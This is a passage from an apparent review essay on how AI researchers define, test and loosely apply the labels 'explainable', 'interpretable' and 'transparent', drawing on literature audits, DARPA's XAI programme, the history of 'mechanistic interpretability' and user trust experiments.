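Their other result is more reliable because it comes from papers they did read. Of the 237 on-topic papers whose abstracts used the right words, 109 (46%) contained no human evaluation. Some authors argued that their system was explainable by design and needed no test. Others trained the system on data from people or compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. A phrase like "human feedback" in an abstract is therefore poor evidence that people tested the explanations. Miller and colleagues complained in 2017 that none of 23 workshop papers on explainable AI included empirical tests. Eleven of the 253 papers cite this complaint, and five of those eleven report no human evaluation, about the same share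 as in the larger group.

The user studies varied in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers omit the number of participants, and some evaluations had only two or three experts. Many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. In many studies, researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. This measures satisfaction rather than understanding. Nauta and colleagues found that 23% of the user studies in their sample involved domain experts in a real application. That is about 16 papers, or 5% of all 312 in the sample.

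None of the 30 voice studies reported a formal evaluation with clinicians, speech therapists or anyone else who might use the explanations. About half of the studies had at least one author with a clinical or other non-technical background, so a lack of contact with doctors does not fully explain the missing evaluations.

Whether a paper can justify its label without a user evaluation depends on how the label is defined. Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for any claim of explainability, but make an exception for scientific work in which experts can check a discovered principle directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim would largely agree, although they allow proxy measures justified by earlier experiments. Rudin, who treats interpretability as a constraint on a model's form, could accept some of the systems that Suh and colleagues scored as zero. The audits show that most authors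 offer no evidence for the strongest sense of "explainable", in which people demonstrably understand the output, but not how many of those authors meant to claim it.

### How authors define the words

Joyce and colleagues looked more directly at what researchers meant by explainability. Before proposing their own definitions of transparency and interpretability, they searched the medical database PubMed for papers on explainable AI in mental health published between January 2018 and April 2022. For each of the 15 original research papers they found, they recorded whether the authors defined explainability, whether the authors evaluated the explanations with human understanding in mind, and whether the authors let the technique they used stand in for a definition.

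| Data in the study | Papers | Define the term | Define it partly | Defer to the method | Evaluate with human use in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans or EEG | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 (3 partly) |
| Surveys | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Physiological measurements | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 (3 partly) |

Only four of the 15 papers contain a full definition, and ten leave the meaning to the method they use, usually some form of feature importance. One paper does both, while another does neither and lacks even a partial definition. Most papers with a section-length argument for explainability explain why doctors need to understand AI and then apply a tool, without a definition to connect the two.

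The two larger groups provide the most direct evidence that usage differs between areas of application. All eight teams with brain data deferred to the method, compared with two of the six with survey data. If deferring were unrelated to the type of data, all four non-deferring papers would fall in the survey group by chance only about once in 67 times. The survey researchers were also much more likely to ask how people would understand the results.

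However, the numbers are so small that reclassifying one paper changes the result. Joyce and colleagues write that, with a single exception, authors who compared many types of model gave no definition and deferred to the method. But their table marks one further paper, a survey study by Ntakolia and colleagues, as not deferring. Changing that entry to match the text would make the split a one-in-18 event. The fields also differed in the technology they used. Six of the eight brain studies used deep learning and none of the survey studies did, so the brain researchers may have deferred because their models were hard to describe in any other way. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the two brain studies that used only regression, a much simpler technique, also deferred.

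People's answers in interviews vary more than a printed definition would suggest. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language technology, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Yet ten described explainability as accounting for a model's output whatever happens inside it, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model's inner workings. At least two of the people who called the words interchangeable must have defined "explainability" in this way. They may treat the words as synonyms in conversation and distinguish them only when asked.

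Dhaini and colleagues expected a gap between research and practice, but the one they found was unexpected. The practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms, while the researchers' definitions varied more. The sample included only five researchers, so one or two unusual answers could produce this difference. The group was also self-selected, since the team contacted 94 people to get its 15 interviews. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that specialists have a settled vocabulary which application authors then misuse. All 15 participants had used methods of the same broad type as SHAP and LIME, but eleven said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

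Most of the larger audits merged the three labels, so they cannot show how the labels differ. Mainali and Weber accepted papers that called a model either explainable or interpretable. Nauta and colleagues treated the two words as equivalent to avoid excluding work. Suh and colleagues searched for "explainable", "understandable", "interpretable" and "transparent" and treated everything they found as explainable AI. Merging the labels was sensible for studying evaluation, but it makes it impossible to tell whether authors who write "interpretable" test their models more often than those who write "explainable". "Transparent" has received the least attention, since only one of these three audits included it in its search.

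The evidence on particular fields is also mostly medical. It covers psychiatry, voice analysis and cardiology, and the interviews add only language technology. Mainali and Weber's sample accepted application papers from any field, but their published breakdown is by explanation method, not by field. Authors in finance, security, engineering and earth science may use the terms in ways that these figures do not show.

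### Whether the wording goes beyond the evidence

A paper can include both a definition and a test and still make too strong a claim. Two audits from 2026 compared the wording of claims in mechanistic interpretability with what the underlying methods can establish. Researchers in this field try to work out how the internal parts of neural networks, such as language models, produce the networks' behaviour. The audits looked at verbs such as "encodes" and "controls" rather than labels like "explainable", and at research on models rather than application papers. They are still relevant here because these researchers specialise in how models work internally. If their claims go beyond their evidence, loose wording is not limited to people who use AI tools from outside their own field.

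Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each on a three-level scale. At the lowest level, researchers observe that two things go together. At the middle level, they change one thing and see whether another changes. At the highest level, they claim to know what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, or to have found the one mechanism responsible.

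Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If the researchers then write that the network "encodes" grammatical number, Joshi and colleagues rate the method at the lowest level and the claim at the highest. They found that 53.5% of the claims could be read more strongly than the method allowed. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so word limits alone do not explain the wording.

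A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and scored the claims, while people defined the levels and reviewed the worked examples it received. They also arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers, which led to corrections in 16% of cases. Seven language models then rated all 186 claims again, and the share they judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the seven and judged 42% too strong using a fixed prompt. All seven agreed on whether a claim was too strong in only 48% of cases. They agreed more on what a method could show than on what a sentence claimed, which suggests that the main difficulty is interpreting the wording.

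Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their rating instructions put the word at the highest level, but a checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim at the lowest, so an author who followed the checklist would fail the audit. They acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean only that a probe can read the information. When they stopped counting claims that were too strong only because of conventional phrases like this, the rate fell to 47%. They also ignored hedges such as "may encode" when rating claims. Their percentage is therefore best read as a measure of how often a hurried reader could be misled, and they warn against using it to call the field's findings unreliable.

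Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, checked whether authors who use causal language state the assumptions it depends on. For instance, when researchers switch off part of a network and a behaviour disappears, they can call that part the cause only if they assume that switching it off did not disturb other parts. A single coder examined ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. In five papers, the authors relied on a performance score in place of the missing argument, and in three more they partly did so.

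Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Their main result was that none has a section on assumptions. This adds almost nothing to the first audit, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and so had almost no way to find such a section. Lin and Liu also counted the papers in which a score takes the place of an argument, and found 19 under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. The coders agreed only weakly on whether an abstract disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement supports their case, since clear statements would have been easy to classify, but it could equally mean that abstracts were the wrong place to look.

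The ten papers that someone checked beyond the abstract are the better evidence. They report a good score instead of explaining why the experiment supports a causal claim. This resembles deferring to the method, as when a psychiatry paper may present a SHAP chart instead of explaining what "explainable" means.

### Variation or change over time

Most of these audits do not compare usage over time, so they cannot show whether terminology has drifted. Text mining could provide that comparison, since a computer can process every abstract in a field. Researchers use a language model to turn each occurrence of a term into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. If a term's embeddings from one year are far from those from a later year, authors have begun to use it in different contexts, so its meaning may have changed.

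In *Beyond frequency measures*, Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026) tested how well word embeddings can identify terms whose meaning has changed. They compared titles and abstracts in astrophysics from 2010 and 2024, and in speech and language processing from 2010 and 2020. Experts reviewed about 500 terms in each field and marked those whose meaning had changed. The researchers ranked the terms by several measures of distance between their old and new embeddings and checked the rankings against the experts' marks.

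The 20 astrophysics terms ranked highest by the best distance measure included 15 that the experts had marked, as did the top 20 ranked by growth in popularity. The top 20 by cosine distance, a standard way of comparing embeddings, included only two, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. Over the whole list, the same best distance measure had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the experts' judgments in either field, while growth in popularity reached 0.39 in astrophysics and 0.18 in language processing. Embeddings did identify some terms that frequency did not, such as "primordial black holes".

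Among the terms that had changed meaning, scores on the best distance measure correlated with popularity (0.65 and 0.69), so a high score for a word like "explainable", which has become much more common, may partly reflect its popularity. When a second expert labelled 215 of the language-processing terms, the two experts agreed on whether the meaning had changed for 58% of them, so even a measure that matched one expert perfectly would be open to dispute.

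Liu and colleagues did not study the three labels, but if "interpretable" appeared mostly near "rule list" in 2012 and mostly near "SHAP" in 2022, its embeddings would probably move under their method. The cause might be drift, with authors starting to apply the word to a different kind of model. Or authors might always have called any model interpretable if something helped people to understand it, and a new tool had become available. The word might also have spread into medicine, where it appears near words for diseases and patients, without changing its meaning.

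The method could also miss a real change. One team might write "we propose an interpretable model for predicting readmission" about system A, the points card, and another might write the same sentence about system B, the boosted trees with a SHAP chart. The embeddings would be nearly identical even though the word described very different systems, and someone would have to read the methods sections to find the difference. Embeddings also cannot show that a word has no definite meaning, since authors can use a word in consistent contexts without meaning anything definite by it.

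Nauta and colleagues give yearly figures for how authors evaluated their methods, but not for what they meant by terms such as "interpretable". Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Evaluation at these conferences improved somewhat, but the meaning of "interpretable" may not have changed.

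Sorting the papers in Mainali and Weber's sample by year would not reveal drift, because each paper had to refer to LIME (2016) or SHAP (2017) to be included. This excluded any earlier author who reserved "interpretable" for rule lists. A suitable study would take papers from before and after these tools appeared, have two coders record what each author applied the label to without knowing the year, and then trace citations between the earlier and later uses. The existing audits show that authors differ in how they define and support the labels, but not that usage has changed over time.

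Joyce and colleagues mention a possible starting point. The developers of MYCIN, an early medical AI program, preferred decision trees because they thought doctors would accept a system only if it could "explain how and why" it had reached a conclusion. In the brain-scan papers of 2020 to 2022, authors applied "explainable" to deep networks with feature-importance scores attached. The two uses clearly differ, and drift is a reasonable guess, but Joyce and colleagues do not trace citations from one to the other. The later authors may have taken the word from the makers of their tools without having read about MYCIN.

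## What pushes authors towards loose use

Authors rarely record why they chose a label, so most explanations of loose use rest on indirect evidence. Texts or testimony document some causes. Others are inferred from facts consistent with them, though nobody has observed their effect on the wording, and the rest are conjecture. The best-documented case concerns a related term, "mechanistic interpretability".

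### How "mechanistic interpretability" came to have four meanings

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of blog posts by OpenAI researchers. Most machine learning research at the time dealt with images, and researchers usually interpreted image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. Many had begun to distrust these maps. Olah instead studied circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a task together, and has since confirmed that he coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency methods.

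In the narrowest of the four senses, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how the network gets from input to output. For example, a language model that reads the letters ABABA can predict that B comes next. Researchers explained this by finding components that locate an earlier A and others that attend to whatever followed it. Testing only inputs and outputs would not count as mechanistic. Observing that a component becomes active when a certain word appears would not count either, since that is only a correlation. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires the whole causal path from input to output. The ABABA finding would not meet it, because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

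The term soon broadened. In 2021, researchers from the same group, by then at Anthropic, defined the field as an attempt to reverse engineer a network's computations, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. This definition gives a goal but does not limit the methods. Reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it, so many authors came to call any inspection of a model's internals mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this drift may have been inevitable.

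The other two meanings depend on who did the research. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018. When Olah's successors turned from images to language in 2021, they used much the same methods, but many of them came from outside NLP. They often worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and they published mostly on blogs and forums. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in this community, did not strictly define mechanistic interpretability but wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and "research taste". He counted activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal activity from one input to another and see whether the output changes, as mechanistic. However, he did not count the paper he credited with the technique. The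 community now also uses saliency methods, from which Olah had wanted to distinguish mechanistic interpretability.

Many NLP researchers then adopted the name "mechanistic", so it can now refer to any research on interpreting AI models. This counts as terminological drift because the early definition has a date and the later uses descend from it. Unlike with "deconvolution", however, readers cannot identify every sense of the term by checking the code. To tell whether a paper is mechanistic in the social sense, they have to know its authors' professional circle.

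Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest several reasons why NLP researchers took up the name "mechanistic interpretability". Charities associated with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for work in the area. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported that people about to start a PhD overwhelmingly named it as the area that excited them most, so supervisors who wanted to recruit them had a reason to use the phrase. The newer community also preferred machine learning conferences and its own workshops to the established NLP venues, so researchers who wanted to reach it had to go to those events.

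The grants and the changing definitions are well documented. The effect of the grants on researchers' wording is an inference, because Saphra and Wiegreffe did not count how many researchers changed their label or compare those who needed the money with those who did not. Both had published in the older community, so their history is one side's view of a dispute, although they credit the newcomers with making the field popular. Their account also explains the label's popularity better than its looseness, because some NLP researchers were already looking for causal mechanisms, and the new name described their work accurately even in the narrowest sense.

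*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, which reserves "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it, give causes, and can be refuted. An explanation should also match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Suppose a network computes x² − y² by multiplying x + y by x − y. For x = 5 and y = 3, it calculates 8 × 2 = 16. A researcher who said that the network squares both numbers and subtracts, 25 − 9 = 16, would predict every output correctly but be wrong about how it works.

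This definition returns to the causal sense and would exclude research that only looks inside a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say their account describes the field "as practised by scientists", but this is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's observation that current research in the field rarely refers to causality. The definition is more convincing as a standard than as a description. Even then, researchers whose work fails the four conditions would still have an incentive to use the name.

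### DARPA and the word "explainable"

The word "explainable" gained the backing of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in August 2016, when the agency invited proposals for a four-year programme. The call for proposals was titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, as was a later survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. A funder can spread a word without asking anyone to use it. Applicants describe their work in the funder's terms, successful applicants put those terms in their project titles, and later authors assume they are the field's name.

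*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) says that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" in the programme's name because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations. The name also reflected an interest in the psychology of explanation. David Gunning, who managed the programme, told applicants in a briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, to expect 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each, which implies a total of $6.4 million to $24 million a year for these teams.

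DARPA chose eleven teams, and Gunning and Aha describe at least six of the projects under titles that contain "explainable". One of the six, led by the University of Texas at Dallas, used a family of models that includes decision trees, which many authors would call interpretable. DARPA's word therefore appeared in project titles even where another label would have fitted. Writers of application papers may have taken the word from these projects, but this is an inference. The usage is older than DARPA's call, which cites work from 1975 onwards on making early AI systems explainable.

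DARPA's own standard for "explainable" was demanding. Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They insist that researchers can measure the effectiveness of explanations only through experiments with people. DARPA planned to have people perform tasks with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and with a conventional system for comparison. Researchers would measure how well users understood the system, whether they knew when to trust it and how well they did the task. Most of the application papers that Mainali and Weber reviewed would have failed this standard, so if DARPA did popularise the label among their authors, its testing requirements did not spread with it.

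The call was less careful about what the adjective describes. It suggests three strategies for producing "explainable models":

- **Deep explanation** changes neural networks so that they learn features people can understand, or adds a way to generate explanations. The examples include Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet.
- **Interpretable models** have a structure that people can follow. The examples include rule lists that Rudin helped to develop.
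- **Model induction** experiments with a black box "to infer an approximate, explainable model". The example is the paper that introduced LIME.

In model induction, "explainable" describes the approximation, not the black box. But DARPA's call also says that a well-designed interface could make existing models "more explainable", which would apply the word to the black box itself. An author who attached a SHAP chart to boosted trees could cite this passage to justify calling the trees explainable. DARPA used the same word for rule lists and for black boxes with explanations attached, two years before Rudin argued that researchers should keep the two apart.

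Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give the programme a larger role in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They write that it funded post-hoc techniques such as LIME and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a classification. In their view, this funding made post-hoc methods mainstream and inherently interpretable models "somewhat of an afterthought".

DARPA's documents support only part of this history. The programme started in May 2017 and the 2016 call already cites the LIME paper, so the programme cannot have paid for LIME's invention. It funded work using Grad-CAM by a team under the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, but the documents do not show that it paid for the method's invention. Interpretable models were one of the three strategies in DARPA's plan, and the teams led by the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Texas at Dallas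 both worked on them.

DARPA's programme may still have helped post-hoc methods more than interpretable models, whatever its managers intended. Showing this would require counting papers on each kind of method before and after 2017 and tracing citations or funding back to DARPA. Tools like LIME may instead have spread because they work on almost any model. DARPA's influence on the titles of its own projects is documented, and its influence on the name of the wider field is a reasonable inference, but its responsibility for the rise of post-hoc methods remains conjecture.

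Afroogh and colleagues also provide a small example of drift. DARPA's 2016 call had included interpretable models. They cite the programme and adopt its aim of user trust, but their glossary defines explainable AI as a subfield that explains black-box models through a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance. They tell readers that their definitions are provisional and that they take a narrow view of the field. Still, a reader who took the history from them without consulting the call might believe that DARPA had meant only post-hoc methods.

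### Legal and ethical demands

Laws and ethical guidelines can encourage loose labels by demanding explanations without specifying a technical property. An author can cite the demand to justify the research, apply an available tool and call the result explainable. Readers may then assume the result meets the demand. Afroogh and colleagues write that the GDPR made explainable AI a "compliance necessity" and influenced research worldwide. This overstates what the law clearly required, since scholars disputed the right to explanation for years. But authors who believed the law required explanations would have felt the same pressure.

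The gap between stated motives and evidence is partly documented. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas recalls organising a workshop on practical uses of explanation methods. Papers on such methods commonly claimed that the work would help in critical applications or increase users' trust, but the organisers saw few real demonstrations. They also received surprisingly few of the application papers they had asked for. This is an organiser's impression rather than a count, but it agrees with what Joyce and colleagues found in psychiatry papers.

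The claim that legal demands cause the loose wording is still only an inference. Authors may write a paragraph about the law because earlier papers had one. It would help to compare lending with astronomy, since lenders often have to give reasons when they refuse credit and astronomers have no similar duty to explain their results. If authors in both fields used "explainable" equally often and equally loosely, legal pressure could not be the main cause. Legal demands can also make authors more precise when someone enforces them. The American guidance on credit refusals, for example, gives a lender's researchers a reason to check whether their SHAP charts are faithful.

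### Easy software

With a software library, an author can produce a SHAP chart for a finished model in a few lines of code, whereas a user evaluation requires participants, a task and often ethical approval. The tool's creators describe its output as an explanation, so the author may adopt the word along with the chart. DARPA recognised the appeal of such tools in its 2016 call, noting that model induction "could apply to almost any machine learning application", and it required the programme's teams to deliver software toolkits.

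Shi and colleagues documented this process for "deconvolution". For the three labels, the evidence is that a large share of application papers use SHAP and only a small share of their authors test it. This could be because authors adopt the label after using the tool, but authors who already want to call their model explainable may also choose the easiest tool that seems to justify it.

The tools' creators are not responsible for every later use of "explainable". The LIME paper's title refers to explaining "the predictions of any classifier", but many application authors go further and call the classifier itself explainable. A researcher could test whether using the tools leads to this by following individual authors over several years. If the same people described similar models as "accurate" before they adopted SHAP and "explainable" afterwards, the tool would be a likely cause.

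### Reviewers, reputation and search terms

Peer reviewers could stop loose use by asking what a label means, but an interdisciplinary paper may reach reviewers who each know only part of the subject. Suppose a medical journal sends a paper with a SHAP chart to a cardiologist and a data scientist. The cardiologist finds the top features medically sensible, and the data scientist recognises the tool as standard. Each may assume that the other has checked whether "explainable" is justified. This is a conjecture, but editors could test it using the reviews they have.

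Lipton and Steinhardt discuss overworked reviewers, but only at machine learning conferences, and they label all the causes they list as speculation. They suggest that the field's rapid growth since about 2012 has left fewer reviewers per paper and fewer experienced ones among them. Less experienced reviewers may miss misused terms. Experienced reviewers with too many papers may fall back on a checklist, which would favour a paper with an explanation chart, however poor, over one without. Conferences also typically review a paper only once. A reviewer may therefore accept a paper with strong results and careless language, because rejecting it would not guarantee that the language is corrected before the paper appears elsewhere.

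One anecdote supports the idea that authors write to impress reviewers. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper. The colleague did not approve of the practice but knew that equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when the equations are hard to follow. A bar chart of Shapley values might impress a medical reviewer in the same way, but the anecdote does not show this.

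Lipton and Steinhardt also speculate that strong results make authors complacent about language, and that the press and investors reward exciting descriptions. Lipton had met investors who were attracted to start-ups by media coverage of the start-ups' research. Human-like descriptions of chatbots increased alongside investment in chatbot companies, but Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell which had caused the other. Their examples involve words that make software sound human or intelligent. "Explainable" instead suggests that software is safe, so it may appeal more to a cautious hospital than to a journalist.

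Newcomers to a field are another suspected cause, since they are more likely to redefine terms they do not know. Lipton and Steinhardt add that experienced researchers do this too, and the history of "deconvolution" supports them. Zeiler co-wrote both the paper that brought the strict meaning into deep learning and the one that first broadened it.

Authors may also choose a label because people search for it. Databases match queries against titles, abstracts and keywords, so a paper that includes "explainable" reaches readers who would otherwise miss it. Some of those readers cite it, and other authors copy its keywords. Such words certainly help readers find papers, because the audits themselves found their papers by searching for them. Mainali and Weber excluded some papers that used the word without any explanation method, but that does not show whether the authors wanted more readers.

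A loose keyword may be harmless. An author who lists "explainable AI" under a paper's abstract may mean only that the paper belongs to that research area. The keyword becomes misleading when the author or a reader treats it as a claim that people can understand the model.

### Words borrowed from other disciplines

AI researchers have taken "explanation" from everyday language and from philosophy and psychology, which have definitions of it and ways to test it. If they borrow the word without these, readers have to supply their own. Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024), in *XAI is in trouble*, describe four problems in the field: disagreement about its scope, a lack of precise and widely adopted definitions, questionable motivations for research, and limited or inconsistent evaluation. They conclude that these problems seem to come from either the "pitfalls of interdisciplinarity" or insufficient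 scientific rigour.

They infer this diagnosis from the state of the literature, and its two parts would have different observable effects. If the cause is the difficulty of working across disciplines, a team with a psychologist should define and test "explainable" better than a team without one. If the cause is a general lack of rigour, authors who use the term loosely should also be careless in testing their model's predictions. Authors who carefully measure accuracy on new patients but never test the explanation would fit the interdisciplinary account better.

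Among the voice studies that Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed, even those with a clinical or other non-technical author reported no formal evaluation with users. But a speech therapist is an expert on voices, not on the psychology of explanation, so the studies do not show whether a co-author from the discipline that supplied the word would have made a difference.

Researchers can borrow a concept together with its standards, as DARPA did when it funded a separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to review research on explanation in psychology and the philosophy of science. According to Gunning and Aha, the team drew up criteria for a good explanation and ways to measure what users understood. Most researchers writing application papers lack the time or money for anything similar, but they could use published criteria.

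Authors may also lack a shared venue for debating terms. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that researchers usually settle disputes over terms by debating them in such venues. For instance, researchers borrowed "extractive" and "abstractive" from work on summarising texts to describe written explanations, then disagreed in print about whether the words fitted. Application papers appear in separate journals for medicine, finance and engineering, so an author in one field may never see an objection published in another. This would let loose use persist even if it did not cause it.

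### Near-synonyms in ordinary English

Many authors may use "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" loosely without intending to, because they treat them as ordinary English words with roughly the same meaning and see no need to define them. An author who writes "we explain the method below" would not define "explain", and may not realise that "explainable" needs more care. Even some of the specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed called "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable.

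Some researchers deliberately use the words interchangeably. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that machine learning researchers who rejected Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes also abandoned the distinction between explanation and interpretation. These researchers think the difference between a model people can follow and a black box with an explanation does not justify separate words.

The innocent explanation accounts well for missing definitions and for authors who alternate between labels. It can even account for missing tests, because someone who takes "explainable" to mean "comes with an explanation" would see nothing to test. It does not easily explain why authors would switch to a word just as money or attention became available for it. The alternative is strategic labelling, in which authors choose a label for the rewards it brings. The two accounts predict different patterns:

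| What a researcher could check | Strategic labelling | Near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, abstracts and grant proposals compared with the main text | The rewarded label is much more common in the first group | Labels vary in a similar way throughout |
| One team's descriptions of the same model for different audiences | The label changes to suit the audience | The label varies without a pattern |
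| Wording before and after a funder adopts a term | Applicants switch to the term more than other researchers do | Both groups change equally or not at all |
| Response when an editor asks for a definition | Authors resist any definition that would cost them the label | Authors readily define or replace the word |

Much of the material for these checks already exists. Successive versions of a preprint can show when an author changed a word, as the 2016 revision of *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* did for "deconvolution". Some conferences publish their reviews, which would show whether a reviewer asked for the change. Grant proposals would be even more informative, but they are often confidential.

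Joshi and colleagues found that claims in mechanistic interpretability papers went beyond the evidence about as often in the main text as in the abstract. Authors would gain most from exaggerating in the abstract, so this is slight evidence against the idea that they word claims loosely for strategic reasons. However, they studied verbs such as "encodes", which nobody uses as a search term or a funding category. The result may not apply to a label that a funder has used as the name of a programme.

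No single check would be decisive, because authors can respond to rewards without noticing. A doctoral student may write "explainable" because every paper on the reading list does, and those papers may be on the list because the word made them easy to find. Search engines and funders would then have influenced the student's wording, even though the student had no strategy. An interviewer who asked about motives would hear a sincere, innocent explanation. To detect the influence of rewards, a researcher would have to look beyond individual motives and compare which papers people found, funded and cited.

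## What loose labels cost the readers who rely on them

A literature reviewer searches for labels such as "explainable", a nurse may take them as a reason to trust a score, a purchaser writes them into a contract, and a researcher uses them to decide which results to compare. Researchers have often tested how explanations affect users, but rarely how the labels do. Much of the harm that loose labels might do to these readers has therefore been warned about but not measured.

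### Literature reviewers

A search for one label misses papers that use another. The paper that introduced SHAP has "interpreting" in its title, and the LIME paper has "explaining". A reviewer who searched titles for "explainable" would find neither.

Searching for word stems solves part of the problem. Nauta and colleagues searched titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", which would match both papers. The search returned 606 papers from the twelve conferences, and 494 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar material. They discarded another 133, more than a quarter, because they were not original work on a method for explaining a machine learning model. Loose labels don't account for all of this extra work, since a stem like "interpret" also matches titles about interpreting sentences or laws. The search also left out "transparent",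 so it would still miss a paper that used only that label in its title.

A broad search also returns papers that have little in common. Searching for the stem "explain" finds both the LIME paper and Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues against using methods like LIME. After merging the terms, Nauta and colleagues classified each paper by its content, including whether an explanation came from a post-hoc method or was built into the model, and which of 14 types it was, such as a heatmap or a set of decision rules. Their readers can still tell inherently interpretable models from black boxes with explanations attached.

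The published totals do not show whether the papers' wording matches these categories. If nearly all papers with "interpretable" in the title presented inherently interpretable models, later reviewers could filter by that word. Readers could check this in the public classified list, because every title on it contains one of the search stems.

The documented burden on reviewers is that they must read papers to sort them, because they can't sort by label alone. It is less clear how many relevant papers a search for only one of the terms misses. A review team could measure this by searching for each term separately and counting the relevant papers that only one search finds.

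### Users who see an explanation

Most user experiments are about explanations rather than the word "explainable", but they matter here because a reader who sees the label expects an explanation to help.

Several recent studies found that explanations raised the trust people reported. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, in patients' recordings. Their average trust was 8.8 in an AI with explanations, which the study calls "transparent AI", 8.4 in their own manual scoring and 7.3 in a black-box AI. The study treats these ratings and the participants' comments as strong signs of misplaced trust, but high trust is misplaced only if the system is less reliable than people believe. One participant called the two versions "blackbox" and "whitebox", so the names may also have influenced the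 ratings.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a loan-approval experiment in which participants made 15 decisions with each AI system and then rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust matched the quality of the systems better.

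*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) also reports higher trust after explanations, whether they were rules, pictures or text. The task used Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. With rules, the total on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9. Some of this modest gain may have come from practice, since participants gave their baseline ratings first.

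Results from clinicians are less consistent. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the gestational age of fetuses first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence rose, but this may be because they were doing the task for the third time. Participants in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, by contrast, agreed on average that explanations had increased their trust, most strongly for feature attributions. Asking people whether something increased their trust is weaker evidence than measuring their trust with and without it. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*,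 concludes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

More trust is useful only if users also understand the system or make better decisions, and application papers do not always check whether they do. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* presents a system for detecting irregular heartbeats. Eleven of twelve cardiologists agreed that its SHAP-based reports increased their trust, which the paper describes as directly addressing the "black box" problem. But the cardiologists could have trusted the reports without understanding the model. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* is more careful. It reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules and that nurses who used them more were more satisfied, but it acknowledges that nobody tested whether the nurses read the explanations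 correctly.

### Empty explanations

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence by giving some people an empty one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 online participants in the United States, divided equally into three groups. They had to choose the best age for invented people to start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. They practised on ten cases, saw the right answers and then took a test of ten more without help.

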